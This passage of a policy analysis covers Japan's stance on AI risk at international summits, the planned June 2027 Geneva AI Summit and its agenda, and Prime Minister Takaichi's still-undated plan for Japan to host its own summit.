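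In June and July, Japan's concern was narrower. It worried about what criminals or hostile states might do with frontier AI, and wanted the means to defend itself. Takaichi's remark in November went further by including a danger that can arise without an attacker. She made it at a meeting on this subject, three weeks after the G7 chair had used the same term, so it took little initiative. Japan also brought no proposal on loss of control comparable to its work on cybersecurity and the reporting framework.

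### Geneva in 2027 and Japan's plan to host

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are the use of AI for prosperity and progress for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will help shape the programme.

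The Swiss government's planned agenda brings back the word "safe", which the New Delhi declaration left out, but applies it to the use of AI rather than its development. The government has left the agenda open to new developments and is organising public consultations and preparatory events. Japan and South Korea could use these to ask for work on risk thresholds or loss of control.

Japan has not secured a date for a summit of its own. According to *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*, Takaichi told officials in December 2025 to arrange one as early as possible, and the plan then was for governments and researchers to discuss issues including AI's risks. She told the same meeting that AI would "dictate our national power" and called for a counteroffensive by government and business. In April 2026 France endorsed Japan's plan to host, and India did so in July. In November Takaichi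 was still speaking of an early date.

She has described the summit's purpose differently to different audiences. At the G7 she connected it with trustworthy AI and cooperation with technology companies, and in November with Japan's strategy for a free and open Indo-Pacific. Later that month, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), Japan was preparing to declare its aim of becoming an AI nation after the United States and China. A summit in Japan could serve that ambition, the original plan to discuss risks, or both, and the government has not published a programme that would show which.
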